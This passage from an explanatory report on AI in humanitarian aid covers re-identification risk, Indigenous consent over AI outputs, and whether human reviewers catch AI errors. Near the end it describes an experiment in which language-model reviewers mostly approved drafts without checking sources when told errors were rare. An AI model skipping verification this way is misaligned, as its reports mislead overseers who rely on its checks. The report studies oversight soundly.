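An analyst could replace the two villages with the name of their district and remove the disability column. This leaves only two combinations, five people in their thirties and three in their sixties, and the blind woman's risk falls to one in three. But an agency reading the table can no longer see that a blind person in the area needs help. The analyst has to calculate the risk again after every such change, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Read the Assessment Results* advises.

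Software can do this arithmetic, but someone has to specify which columns a searcher could use. *Measuring Risk*, an online guide to these methods, explains that the choice depends partly on what other datasets are available. It can also require local knowledge. The UK Data Service's *Disclosure Assessment* describes a household survey in northern Ghana in which so few people came from each named community that respondents were very easy to identify. The reviewers solved this by excluding the community names. They also considered the type of fuel each household used and the material of its walls, but only someone who knew the area could judge the risk from those columns. For example, if only one house in a village has cement walls, the wall material would identify the household.

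### How OCHA's data platform screens uploads

OCHA runs the Humanitarian Data Exchange, or HDX, where aid organisations publish data for anyone to use. It works as a human-in-the-loop system for the riskiest files, because they stay hidden until a member of staff has reviewed them. The screening has several stages:

1. The contributor declares what the file contains. HDX refuses personal data. It places *microdata*, meaning records about single people or households, under review, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data says will take place within 24 hours.
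2. Software scans the file for signs of sensitive data, such as revealing column headings. As HDX's *Introducing DLP* explains, the public can't open a flagged file until someone has examined it.
3. Staff manually review every dataset, flagged or not. For microdata, they choose the key variables and calculate the risk with a free program called sdcMicro.
4. HDX publishes the microdata if the global risk is below 3 per cent and no individual has a high risk. Otherwise, the contributor can alter the data and try again, or publish only a description and let people request the file.

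By the simple formula, a global risk below 3 per cent means an average of more than 33 people for each combination of key variables. Some people can still be completely exposed. In a table of 1,000 people, for example, ten might be unique and the other 990 might fall into ten groups of 99. That makes 20 combinations and a global risk of 2 per cent, yet anyone who knows one of the ten unique people could find their row.

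The condition about individuals should block the release of this table. Pouye and Sahlu's account of HDX's procedure mentions only the 3 per cent rule, which the table would pass. An organisation that copies HDX's threshold should also copy the condition about individuals, and decide what counts as a high individual risk before it looks at the results.

The Centre for Humanitarian Data advises organisations to set a threshold according to who will receive the data and how sensitive it is in that setting, so 3 per cent isn't a universal standard. A list of households by type of roof might be safe to publish at 3 per cent, but a survey on support for rebels might not be safe at any threshold.

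### When the group is the target

These calculations protect individuals, but they can make a dataset look safe when it endangers a whole group. Suppose a table of religion and location shows 400 families of a persecuted faith sheltering in one valley. Because 400 families share the same combination, each has a calculated risk of 1/400, or 0.25 per cent, which is far below HDX's threshold. But a militia could use the table to attack these families without knowing which is which, and a larger group would put more families in danger while lowering the calculated risk.

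The IASC's and OCHA's rules on data responsibility cover this kind of harm to a group, but they are hard to apply. HDX tries to keep out data that identifies communities or demographic groups and may endanger them, but the Centre for Humanitarian Data acknowledges that such data is harder to spot without deeper analysis. A program can count matching rows, but it can't determine which groups are being targeted or by whom.

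AI makes maps of displaced people much easier to produce. Al-Emadi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring*, describe two examples. After the earthquakes of February 2023, researchers in Qatar worked with the UN Development Programme to collect more than 94 million tweets. A language model picked out requests for help and shelter from the tweets that mentioned a place, and the team mapped these requests by district in Türkiye. For Syria, they used another model to count cars in satellite images of 28 cities. The counts often rose and fell with recorded displacement.

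Whether either kind of map is safe to publish depends on what its readers already know, even though the aim was to help aid workers and neither map records anyone's religion. Suppose everyone knows that a religious minority fled a certain town in March. If the map shows that the number of cars in a nearby valley tripled that month, readers can infer where they probably went.

Errors in a map may also endanger other people. If a false cluster of requests suggests that a minority is hiding in a valley, a militia might raid the farmers who live there. In a test on 500 tweets, about 27 per cent of the posts that the language model labelled as requests or offers of shelter were something else, and the model missed 60 per cent of the real ones. Al-Emadi and colleagues advise checking information from social media against other sources.

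The agency could publish totals for a whole province, wait until the families have moved, or give the exact map only to the organisations delivering water. It also needs to compare each release with earlier ones. If a public report lists 412 displaced families in a district, and a later map shows four camps with a total of 372 families, anyone can work out that 40 families are outside those camps. People from the group are often best placed to judge these risks, whether or not they also have a right to control the data.

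### What AI adds to the risk

Ali and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer details such as a person's location and income from context, even after someone has removed the obvious identifiers. For example, a woman might tell an interviewer about church bells, a river ferry and a bridge destroyed by an airstrike in May. Together, these individually harmless details could reveal her religion and village.

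A neighbour could always have made that guess, but AI lets someone who has never visited the country try it on thousands of transcripts. A tool that saves an aid agency time when sorting interviews would probably save a hostile intelligence service time too.

Ali and colleagues took precautions against this in their own research. Before using GPT-6 to help translate and code their interviews, they removed names and made locations, roles and other details more general. They also asked a person who knew the volunteer network to check whether any combination of role and place in the published paper could identify someone. An aid agency could also ask a model on its own server to guess each speaker's village and religion from the transcript. A correct guess would show that the transcript needs more editing, but a wrong one wouldn't prove it safe.

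A summary can also put back details that an analyst took out. Suppose the agency removes the villages and the disability column from the invented survey, but then has a model summarise the original interviews. The summary might report that a soldier assaulted a blind woman in her sixties in village A. Asking the model for a striking example makes this more likely, because the most striking case is often the rarest. The agency should produce the summary from the cleaned data where it can. If it needs the original interviews, the person checking for exposure should review the table, the summary and any map together, because each could look safe by itself.

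Keeping the data on the agency's own computers reduces one risk but may make the output less accurate. Marston and colleagues found seven configurations that were both reliable and less than 1 per cent likely to choose a completely unrelated label. An organisation can run only one of these, GPT-oss-120b, on its own server, and it was weak at recognising discrimination. Gemma 4 31B can also run locally and was strong on discrimination, but 1.2 per cent of its labels were unrelated, slightly above the 1 per cent limit. For interviews with a persecuted minority, Gemma may be the better choice. An agency that uses GPT-oss-120b instead should have people read more of the interviews for signs of discrimination.

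## When must a community itself approve an output?

An AI output should require a community's approval if it uses knowledge the community controls, or if an organisation will treat it as evidence of what the community thinks or has agreed to. Staff can check whether such an output is true and whether it exposes anyone, but these checks don't give them the right to use it. Indigenous peoples hold collective rights over their knowledge, although few of the instruments that recognise those rights bind aid organisations directly. Other communities, such as the residents of a refugee camp, depend much more on what organisations choose to offer them.

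### Accurate, anonymous and still wrong

Suppose the drought leaflet, which a language model drafted from notes of interviews with Indigenous elders, tells readers that a spring below a red cliff holds water all year. A hydrologist confirms this, and the sentence names nobody. Publishing it could still wrong the community, for several reasons:

- The location may be secret, known only to people who have gone through a ceremony.
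- The knowledge may be seasonal, so that people speak of the place only at certain times of year.
- It may belong to women alone, or to one family that looks after the spring.
- The people may own it together, so the elder who mentioned the spring had no right to give it to outsiders by herself.

An outside reviewer often can't see these restrictions, because the notes record what the elder said but not who may hear it. The elder's signature on a consent form isn't enough, because it covers only her own participation and the knowledge also belongs to other people. An employee from the community may recognize a restriction but can't waive it unless the community has given her that authority.

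AI also tends to separate information from the conditions attached to it. A model that summarises an archived recording may leave out a note that people should play it only in winter, and the summary could then be published in another season. A model can also combine a plant's name from one source, its medical use from another and its location from a third. Each source may have been public, but nobody in the community agreed to publish the combination.

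Not every text for or about an Indigenous people needs the community's approval. An Indigenous-language notice of a clinic's opening hours needs a fluent speaker to check it, and a summary of a land ruling needs a lawyer. Sending every such text to a council of elders would waste the elders' time and delay useful information.

### Which rules give a community this authority?

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 31 is the most relevant to the drought leaflet because it recognises Indigenous peoples' right to maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. Article 11 calls on states to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) or against a people's own laws.

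Under Article 18 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples take part in decisions through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Under Articles 19 and 32, states are to consult those representatives to obtain free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect Indigenous peoples or approving projects that affect their lands and resources. Articles 41 and 42 call on UN bodies to help put the Declaration into effect, which gives communities a reason to hold UNHCR and WFP to it even though no court can enforce it against them.

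de Moerloose, in *Indigenous Peoples’ Free, Prior and Informed Consent and the World Bank Safeguards*, describes FPIC as gaining acceptance in international human rights law over the past 30 years. Its exact meaning is still disputed. For the leaflet, "free" should at least mean that refusing doesn't cost the community its food aid, and "prior" should mean that the agency asks before it gives the elders' notes to a model. "Informed" means the elders know who will read the leaflet and whether the AI company may keep the notes.

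The CARE principles apply similar ideas to data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. In Canada, First Nations use OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Possession means physically holding the data, for instance on the First Nation's own server, which makes the other three much easier to enforce.

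Traditional Knowledge Labels, from the non-profit Local Contexts, are tags that a community attaches to a digital record. The community can use a label to tell users that a song is for a certain season, or that only women should see a photograph. In 2024, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted a treaty on patents that draw on genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, and the traditional knowledge associated with them. Under the treaty, a patent applicant has to disclose which people provided the knowledge behind the invention.

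| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it governs | Does it reach AI outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Declaration | States, as a political commitment; courts may apply it where national law adopts it | Heritage, knowledge, land and decisions affecting Indigenous peoples | Yes in principle, because control over knowledge isn't limited to collecting it |
| FPIC | States whose law requires it, and organisations whose own rules or contracts do | The action that someone proposes to the community | Only if the request covered the output |
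| CARE | Organisations that adopt it | Collection and use of Indigenous data | Yes, as a form of use, but nobody enforces it |
| OCAP | Organisations that agree to it, often by contract | First Nations' information in Canada | Yes, if the agreement covers reports and publications |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Nobody by themselves | How people should treat a labelled record | Only if the software keeps the label and users follow it |
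| WIPO treaty | Countries that join, once it is in force | Patent applications | Only when someone seeks a patent |

The WIPO treaty is the only one in the table that binds its parties under international law, but it does the least for a community that wants to refuse. It requires patent applicants to disclose where the knowledge came from but doesn't require the community's consent, so a company could name the community correctly and still patent an invention the community opposed. An applicant who doesn't know the source can declare that instead, which might well be true if a model trained on scraped text suggested the plant compound.

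An agency can close most of these gaps with one clause in its agreement with the community. The clause should require separate permission to record an interview, to process it with AI and to publish the result.

### How the Navajo Nation approves research

The Navajo Nation, in the south-western United States, has had its own board for reviewing research on people since 1996. Its procedure predates generative AI, but it is a useful model because the Board reviews the results as well as the plan. In outline, it works like this:

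1. **The local community is asked first.** Researchers seek support from the chapters, the Nation's local governments, where they want to work. A chapter records its support in a resolution, and it can decline.
2. **The Board reviews the plan.** It can approve the study, require changes or refuse.
3. **Each participant decides.** A person can refuse even if the chapter and the Board have both agreed.
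4. **The researchers keep a record.** It includes the resolutions, the Board's approval with any conditions, and the participants' consent. The data belong to the Nation.
5. **The Board reads the results before publication.** Researchers submit their manuscript and need approval to publish it.
6. **Consent can end.** A participant can leave the study, and the Board can suspend or withdraw its approval.

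Suppose researchers use a language model to summarise 60 interviews about drought, and the summary mentions a ceremony that one speaker described in passing. The Board could not have foreseen this from the original plan, but it can still have the passage removed because the researchers send it the draft before anyone outside the project reads it.

Withdrawal is the step that works least well for AI. Researchers can delete a recording and stop distributing a leaflet, but they can't recall copies that people already have, or easily remove an interview from a model trained on it. The agreement should therefore state what withdrawal will achieve at each stage. If it would achieve nothing after training, the community needs to know that before it agrees.

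An aid agency can't simply copy this arrangement. The Board reviews research, so it might not cover an emergency leaflet, and approval can take many months. The Board also relies on a government with its own laws and staff. A village of 300 people may have only a council, and the agency should then work with that council and pay its members for their time.

### Language books by authors who may not exist

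By October 2024, language teachers in Canada were warning each other about a series of books on Amazon advertised as teaching Plains Cree, Ojibwe, Blackfoot and other Indigenous languages. The books cost about 45 to 65 Canadian dollars and had nearly identical covers. Their authors had impressive biographies but could not be traced elsewhere, according to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*.

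Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates work on the Ojibwe language for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought one of them. She told Anishinabek News (*Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*) that it looked like a good resource at first but was full of wrong translations. She said the supposed author's name and home community changed to suit the language being sold.

She believed that AI had made the book, and an analysis from a language technology group at the University of Alberta gives some support for this. In ALTLab's *AI* (2024), the writer asked ChatGPT for Cree material and got results resembling the suspect books: mostly strings that looked like Cree but made no sense, with an occasional correct item. This shows that a chatbot could have produced the books but doesn't prove that one did, though whether one did makes little difference to a learner.

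It took an inquiry from APTN News to get Amazon to remove one title, the Plains Cree book. The removal protected later customers but didn't help people who had already bought it. Buyers could have avoided the book more easily if genuine books carried a mark of approval from the people whose language they teach. The Anishinabek Nation already has someone qualified to give that approval.

First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), a First Nations-led organisation in British Columbia, warns that fabricated material can do disproportionate harm to languages with few living fluent speakers. A wrong French dictionary would do limited damage, because millions of speakers would notice the errors. The Council also cites a case from emergency work in which US federal services sent out unintelligible information in Alaska Native languages. People believe AI translated it, though the Council doesn't present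 this as proven.

Errors can also spread from one AI system to the next. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* examined Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Inuit language spoken in Canada. The magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than several sentences contained machine-generated passages. Wikipedia can be the largest online source for a small language, so new models are trained on these pages and produce more text with the same mistakes.

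An agency takes a risk if it checks translations against material it finds online. A reviewer who doesn't speak the language might find the same phrase on Wikipedia and in a printed phrasebook and take that as confirmation, but both could have come from a model similar to the one that produced the translation. A speaker whom the community recognises needs to check it. If a text claims to teach the language or pass on elders' teachings, the community's language authority should decide whether it is released at all.

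### When does the World Bank require consent?

Development projects have more detailed rules than most aid programmes. The World Bank's environmental and social standard on Indigenous peoples applies when they live in a project area or have a collective attachment to it, even if the project would benefit them. The borrower, usually a government, must always consult them. It needs their FPIC in three circumstances, which the World Bank's *ESF Guidance Note 7 Indigenous Peoples* (2018) reproduces and explains:

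- The project would harm land or natural resources that they traditionally own, use or occupy.
- It would relocate them from such land.
- It would significantly affect cultural heritage that matters to their identity, or to their cultural, ceremonial or spiritual life.

The standard doesn't name AI, but the third circumstance could cover some AI outputs, because the Bank counts knowledge, skills and practices as cultural heritage. For example, it could cover a public map of burial grounds that a model built from old survey notes, if the map's effect was significant. The borrower also needs consent to use cultural heritage commercially. The Bank gives traditional medicinal knowledge as an example, so a Bank-funded company that sold an app built on healers' remedies would need consent from the healers' people first and would have to share the profits with them.

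The standard also covers groups that can't be consulted because they live in voluntary isolation. Contact can expose them to diseases against which they have no immunity, so the Bank won't proceed with any part of a project that would lead to undesired contact. By the same reasoning, an agency shouldn't publish an AI-made map of forest clearings that reveals where such a group lives, and it shouldn't treat the group's lack of objection as approval.

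Consent can apply to only part of a project. If a road crosses several districts, the borrower may need FPIC only for the stretch through Indigenous land. If the Bank can't establish that the community has consented, that part stops, and the planners might have to reroute the road. A later change that adds significant risks may require fresh consent. An agency should treat a change in how it uses AI the same way. For example, if elders let an agency use a model to translate their stories, the agency would have to ask again before using the translations to train a public chatbot.

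### Why an AI summary can't prove consent

Consultations produce hours of recordings in several languages, so a project team may want to summarise them with AI. Suppose 80 people attend meetings about the road, and the summary reports that residents broadly supported it but raised concerns about a burial ground. Even if the summary were accurate, the team still wouldn't know whether the community had agreed.

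The model can't supply information that nobody said aloud at the meeting. The six people who raised the concern might be the families responsible for the burial ground. The others might want a road but reject this route, or might expect the council to decide next month. Perhaps nobody at the meeting had the authority to agree to anything.

The World Bank defines consent as collective support that a people reaches through a culturally appropriate process. The borrower must document the negotiating process that both sides accepted and its outcome, including dissenting views. A summary of what people said is at most part of that record, and it may leave out the minority's objections, which the borrower must include.

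The proof of a community's approval should be the agreement itself, in whatever form the community uses, with a record of who gave it and why they had the authority. If the community agrees orally, the proof could be a recording of its representatives stating the terms. AI can help prepare a draft, provided that the representatives hear it in their own language, correct it and approve the final version. If they refuse, they should be able to have the record say so.

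Conservation organisations face the same issue, since they often work on Indigenous land. WWF's *10 things to know about FPIC* (2024) describes free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) as a right and therefore a requirement, not just good practice, and commits WWF to following it in its own activities. If a ranger's app uses hunters' knowledge to map where a rare animal is likely to be, the map could also help poachers. WWF's commitment would support asking the hunters' community before anyone uses the map.

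### What the Kakuma refugees were asked

Refugees in a camp may belong to many peoples and come from several countries. Some are Indigenous and keep their rights when they flee, but the camp as a whole isn't an Indigenous people with its own recognised right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Its residents still have to live with the decisions agencies make about all of them.

In December 2024, CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya, a media organisation that had worked in Kakuma for years, asked refugees there and in the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement how they wanted to take part in decisions about AI. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this the first documented effort to involve refugee communities in the design and governance of AI. The consultation was a pilot, and the refugees weren't deciding whether to approve an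 actual system.

In fieldwork described in CDAC Network's *Why community engagement is the smart strategy for AI in humanitarian response*, one participant said, "We need to be involved in decisions because we refugees are the ones affected." Young people were eager to discuss how technology affected their lives, which suggests that the subject isn't too complicated for a community to discuss. But earlier consultations had sometimes ignored what people said, so they had little reason to trust a new one. CDAC Network credits the pilot to FilmAid's existing relationships, which an agency arriving with a finished chatbot and a two-week deadline wouldn't have.

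Refugees in Kakuma had good reason to care about how agencies sort people, because WFP and UNHCR had moved from giving everyone aid to dividing refugees into categories with different levels of help, including none for some. According to the Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* (2025), refugees protested in the streets and demanded aid for all, and the agencies then negotiated with community leaders. The system involved the same kind of decision as an AI ranking, though the Initiative doesn't describe it as an AI project.

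### How much of a veto does SAFE AI give?

CDAC Network drew on the Kakuma work for its SAFE AI framework, which refers to community "rights to consultation and veto". According to a companion guide by McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance*, an organisation shouldn't go ahead with a high-risk system unless the community has real influence over whether it is built and how it operates.

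McElhinney and colleagues set several conditions for community approval. The community needs information about the system's design, performance and limitations, and a way to escalate concerns if the organisation breaks its promises. It must be able to force a review at set decision points and to have the system paused or stopped. The organisation must record each decision and the reasons for it.

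On paper, the power to stop a system is a veto. But the same guide tells organisations to define which decisions are open to the community and to be clear about those they can't share. If a decision belongs to the organisation alone, the organisation need only say so and give its reasons. An agency could therefore be honest about the limits while keeping the choice of software to itself and letting the community decide only the wording of its messages, which few people would call a veto.

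The veto also applies to systems more than to single outputs. Residents who can stop a chatbot don't automatically get to approve a leaflet it writes about their customs. Stopping a ranking system also doesn't bring back aid for everyone, because the agency would still have too little money and have to choose recipients some other way. If the alternative is the old list, which has more errors, the community needs to know that before it votes.

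A useful veto would have clear rules for who can use it, what they can stop and what happens next. For example, a committee of refugees might have the right to suspend a ranking before the first payment based on it, and the agency might agree in advance to continue last month's payments for four weeks while the two sides negotiate. Without such a fallback, a veto could cut off payments to the families it was meant to protect, and the committee would be under heavy pressure not to use it.

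### Who speaks for a divided community?

Members of a community may disagree, and an agency can usually find someone who will say yes. The World Bank doesn't require consent to be unanimous. It considers the right representatives to be those whom most of the affected people regard as legitimate, whether they are chiefs, a council of elders or an assembly. Individuals who object don't have a veto, but the borrower must record their views.

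This works reasonably well for a road, which the whole community will use and live with, but badly for restricted knowledge. Suppose 12 women in a community of 300 adults hold the knowledge of a medicine used in childbirth. An assembly votes 250 to 50 to include it in a health leaflet, with all 12 women voting against. If the community's own rules give those women control, the assembly's vote can't replace their consent. The agency should ask who holds the knowledge before it asks who leads the community.

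Asking "the traditional authorities" for approval can hand power to a few older men who shut everyone else out, and an agency that defers to them may help them exclude others. World Bank guidance therefore asks borrowers to pay particular attention to women, young people, the poor and people with disabilities. This may mean holding separate meetings. McElhinney and colleagues also recommend confidential ways to comment, because someone who opposes a leader in public may face reprisals.

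Sometimes two neighbouring peoples share the same knowledge, and only one agrees to release it. The agency should then leave it out of the leaflet, unless someone's safety depends on including it. Publishing it would overrule the people that refused. Leaving it out prevents the people that agreed from sharing it in the leaflet, but they can still share it themselves.

### When the answer is slow to come

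A community may need weeks to decide, since elders live far apart and some discussions have to wait for the right season. The World Bank lists sufficient time as an element of good-faith negotiation. An agency that must print a drought leaflet tomorrow can't wait, but it can usually avoid using the knowledge without permission. For example, it can leave out the spring's location and list the places where water trucks stop instead.

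Before the dry season, the agency could also go through 40 pieces of information with the people who hold them and sort each into one of three groups: public, for emergencies only, or never for release. The emergency group would need a named contact and a date when the permission expires. The community would then have given prior approval, so staff could print the cleared information without a new meeting.

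The hardest case is when a family has run out of water, the secret spring is the only source within reach, and nobody can contact the elders. It would be wrong to let people die to protect a secret, and many custodians would surely agree. The agency should tell the family where the spring is or drive them there, which discloses far less than publishing the location. One family's emergency doesn't justify putting the spring on a permanent map. The agency should tell the custodians what it did as soon as it can reach them.

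The agency has no consent if the community hasn't answered. If a form treated two weeks of silence as approval, most of the people counted as approving by default would be those who had no phone signal.

### Knowledge that is already in a model

Much Indigenous knowledge is already online in digitised field notes, missionary dictionaries and academic papers, which often predate the idea of community consent. Commercial models were probably trained on some of it. The First Peoples' Cultural Council warns that communities don't get enough information about the risks of sharing their data for AI. For older material, communities may never have been asked.

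Developers can't reliably remove one fact from a trained model, and training a new model without the material is expensive. A community can ask a company to exclude its archives from the next version, and an agency that buys AI services can require such exclusions in its contracts. Article 11 of the UN Declaration supports a claim to redress, but it is addressed to states, so the community would still need a national law or a willing company.

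An agency has more control over its own outputs. It can block its chatbot from answering questions about ceremonies or medicinal plants, and refer people to the community. A broad block is safer than a detailed one, because a list of forbidden place names would reveal them to whoever runs the software. If a detailed check is necessary, someone from the community can keep the list and check drafts against it.

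An agency still has reason to ask the community before repeating a fact that is already public, though the case for keeping it secret is weaker. A 1931 field note in a university library might reach a few scholars a year, whereas a leaflet that repeats it reaches thousands of people. The leaflet would also give the agency's backing to a note that could be wrong.

Some communities prefer to build their own tools. CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that some First Nations are turning to AI systems that use knowledge the community selects and controls. Such a tool won't erase anything from ChatGPT, but it gives an agency a better source to consult and lets the community add, correct or withdraw an entry without waiting for a company to train a new model.

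### Consultation for show

An organisation can hold every required meeting with a community and still ignore what people say. McElhinney and colleagues include under "participation washing" both consulting people without giving them real power over the decision and relying on the community's unpaid work.

The record of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, shows why the number of consultations isn't enough evidence. According to *Missing PS7*, by the human rights research group NomoGaia, IFC flagged 47 projects for possible effects on Indigenous peoples between 2012 and 2020. It nominally applied its Indigenous peoples standard to 29 and publicly documented consent in only one. IFC may have unpublished records, and not every project would have required free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), but consent that outsiders can't examine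 gives an affected community little protection.

Indigenous organisations make a similar complaint about IFC's current review of its rules. The *Joint Statement to World Bank and IFC 2026* (June 2026), published by AIPP, a network of Indigenous organisations in Asia, reports few concrete results from two years of engagement and calls for full respect for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). IFC expected its public consultation to run until March 2028, so it still has time to show which of the statement's recommendations it accepts.

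The timing of the first meeting is a good sign of whether an agency is serious about seeking a community's approval for AI. McElhinney and colleagues want the conversation to begin before anyone proposes AI, with refusal as an acceptable result. If the agency has already signed a three-year contract and announced a launch date, a refusal would be expensive, and the community can probably tell. The agency should also be able to point to something that people's objections changed or stopped. If it has consulted 20 communities about its AI tools and never altered a plan, it probably wasn't listening.

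## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Reviewers catch some errors, but in several experiments they missed most. They did better when they had time to check the outputs and had evidence that didn't come from the AI. An organisation that makes a person approve every output therefore still needs to measure how many wrong ones get through.

Most of the research is on reviewers in benefits offices, clinics and courts rather than aid agencies. How well the findings apply to aid work depends on what those reviewers could see and how quickly they had to decide.

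### Early doubts about oversight

In 2019, Green and Chen recruited people online and asked them to make predictions about criminal defendants and loan applicants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score made their predictions more accurate on average. But participants couldn't tell how accurate the score or their own predictions were, so they didn't rely on the score more when it was more accurate. These people weren't judges or loan officers, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers, so the result is weak evidence of how an experienced caseworker would behave.

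Green later looked at the wider research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests human overseers can't reliably protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility, although policymakers had hoped they would. He also argued that assuming they can causes further harm, because it gives agencies a false sense of security and makes it easier for vendors and policymakers to avoid responsibility.

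That second argument holds even if reviewers are fairly useful. A manager who believes her staff catch 95% of the errors in a ranking might approve a system that she would reject if she knew they caught only 30%.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The experiment closest to aid work involved people who help low-income Americans apply for food assistance. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles and gave each 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers planted wrong suggestions so that some caseworkers had a much less accurate chatbot than others.

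| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, because caseworkers often didn't know the answers themselves. But on the questions they found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered such a question correctly by themselves, only about 25 would after seeing a wrong suggestion.

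Caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those with a chatbot that was always correct were right only 65% of the time, although they could have scored 100% by copying it. The control group scored 22%. Caseworkers seem to have had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The task is very similar to that of an aid worker who uses a chatbot to tell a family whether it qualifies. But an aid worker could look up the rule, while the researchers asked participants not to use Google or other tools. Also, 37% of the participants failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the results because real caseworkers are distracted too, which seems right for an aid office in a crisis.

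One of the researchers works for Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the study. That chatbot answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of Nava's tool tended to decline during a 14-week trial in real offices. Caseworkers in practice may therefore see fewer suggestions, good or bad, than those in the experiment did.

### Doctors who sent the draft

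Reviewers of written drafts have a different task, because they are not prompted on screen to choose an answer. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a set of 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, either false statements or potentially harmful omissions.

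epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a study in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to fix the errors adequately, and the doctors sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study is small, and the doctors knew that no patient would receive the replies. Still, moderators who approve a chatbot's answers to refugees do much the same job, usually with less training in the subject and often in a second language.

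Experienced reviewers catch more errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

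The figures show how a run of good advice affects a trained person's judgement. They don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes with a real product, because the researchers made nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong. An officer who has approved 50 correct fraud flags could easily be in the same position as the radiologists when the 51st is raised against the wrong family.

### Reviewers who could check

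Reviewers have also done well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied lawsuits in Los Angeles by companies that buy unpaid debts. Most defendants never respond, so court staff have to check whether the company has proved its case. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether each legal requirement is met and links to the passage in the court file that supports its answer.

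In one study, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Students who used an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. They also judged the requirements more accurately than students without it, by about five percentage points, and took 26% less time.

However, the students were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant would have been alone, so almost all of their improvement over unaided students came from having a good assistant. If they caught most of its mistakes, they must also have overruled a fair number of its correct recommendations.

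This study is encouraging for anyone who checks aid decisions against documents. A caseworker could click on a recommendation and see the line in a rent contract that supports it. The study is less relevant when the file lacks the necessary information. For example, a citation would not help her discover that a father listed as working had died in March.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-protection hotline where staff used a risk score to decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it estimated the risk incorrectly, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This counts against Green's pessimism, since these were professionals making real decisions. They also had reports about the child to compare with the score, which probably made errors easier to spot.

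### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. It can lead a person to act on a wrong instruction, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. An aid officer might cut off a family's assistance because the software wrongly flagged them, or overlook an obvious forgery because the software didn't flag it.

The bias gets stronger as an output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone. The review also reports that AI explanations don't consistently help and can make people trust a wrong answer more.

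High volume makes this worse by leaving reviewers less time to check. The Los Angeles court spends about four minutes on each case file, and the files average 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had granted all six. The law students without AI rejected eight out of 11 such cases. Four minutes is plainly too little for 55 pages, but the students had a checklist as well as more time, so time alone may not explain the gap.

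When errors are rare, people may also stop expecting them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a related effect in an experiment that seems to have used language models, not people, as reviewers. When the reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong, when in fact 30% were, 29 out of 40 approved a draft without looking anything up. None did so when told the true rate. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it. People may not behave like these models, but the result is a good reason not to tell staff that a tool is "97% accurate" unless someone has tested it on their own cases.

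Fluent writing is another likely cause, though the evidence is limited. Clumsy sentences used to be a useful sign that the writer was confused, and language models rarely write them. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it covers didn't directly test whether fluent text increases automation bias. A persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that methods that made language models more persuasive also made them less accurate. It measured whether people changed their opinions, so it is weak evidence of how well a reviewer with the source documents would catch errors.

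Many reviewers also lack independent information. If a caseworker sees only the data the model used, she can check its arithmetic but not whether the family still lives at the address on file. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer must know enough about the risk and how to reduce it, and must have the power to act.

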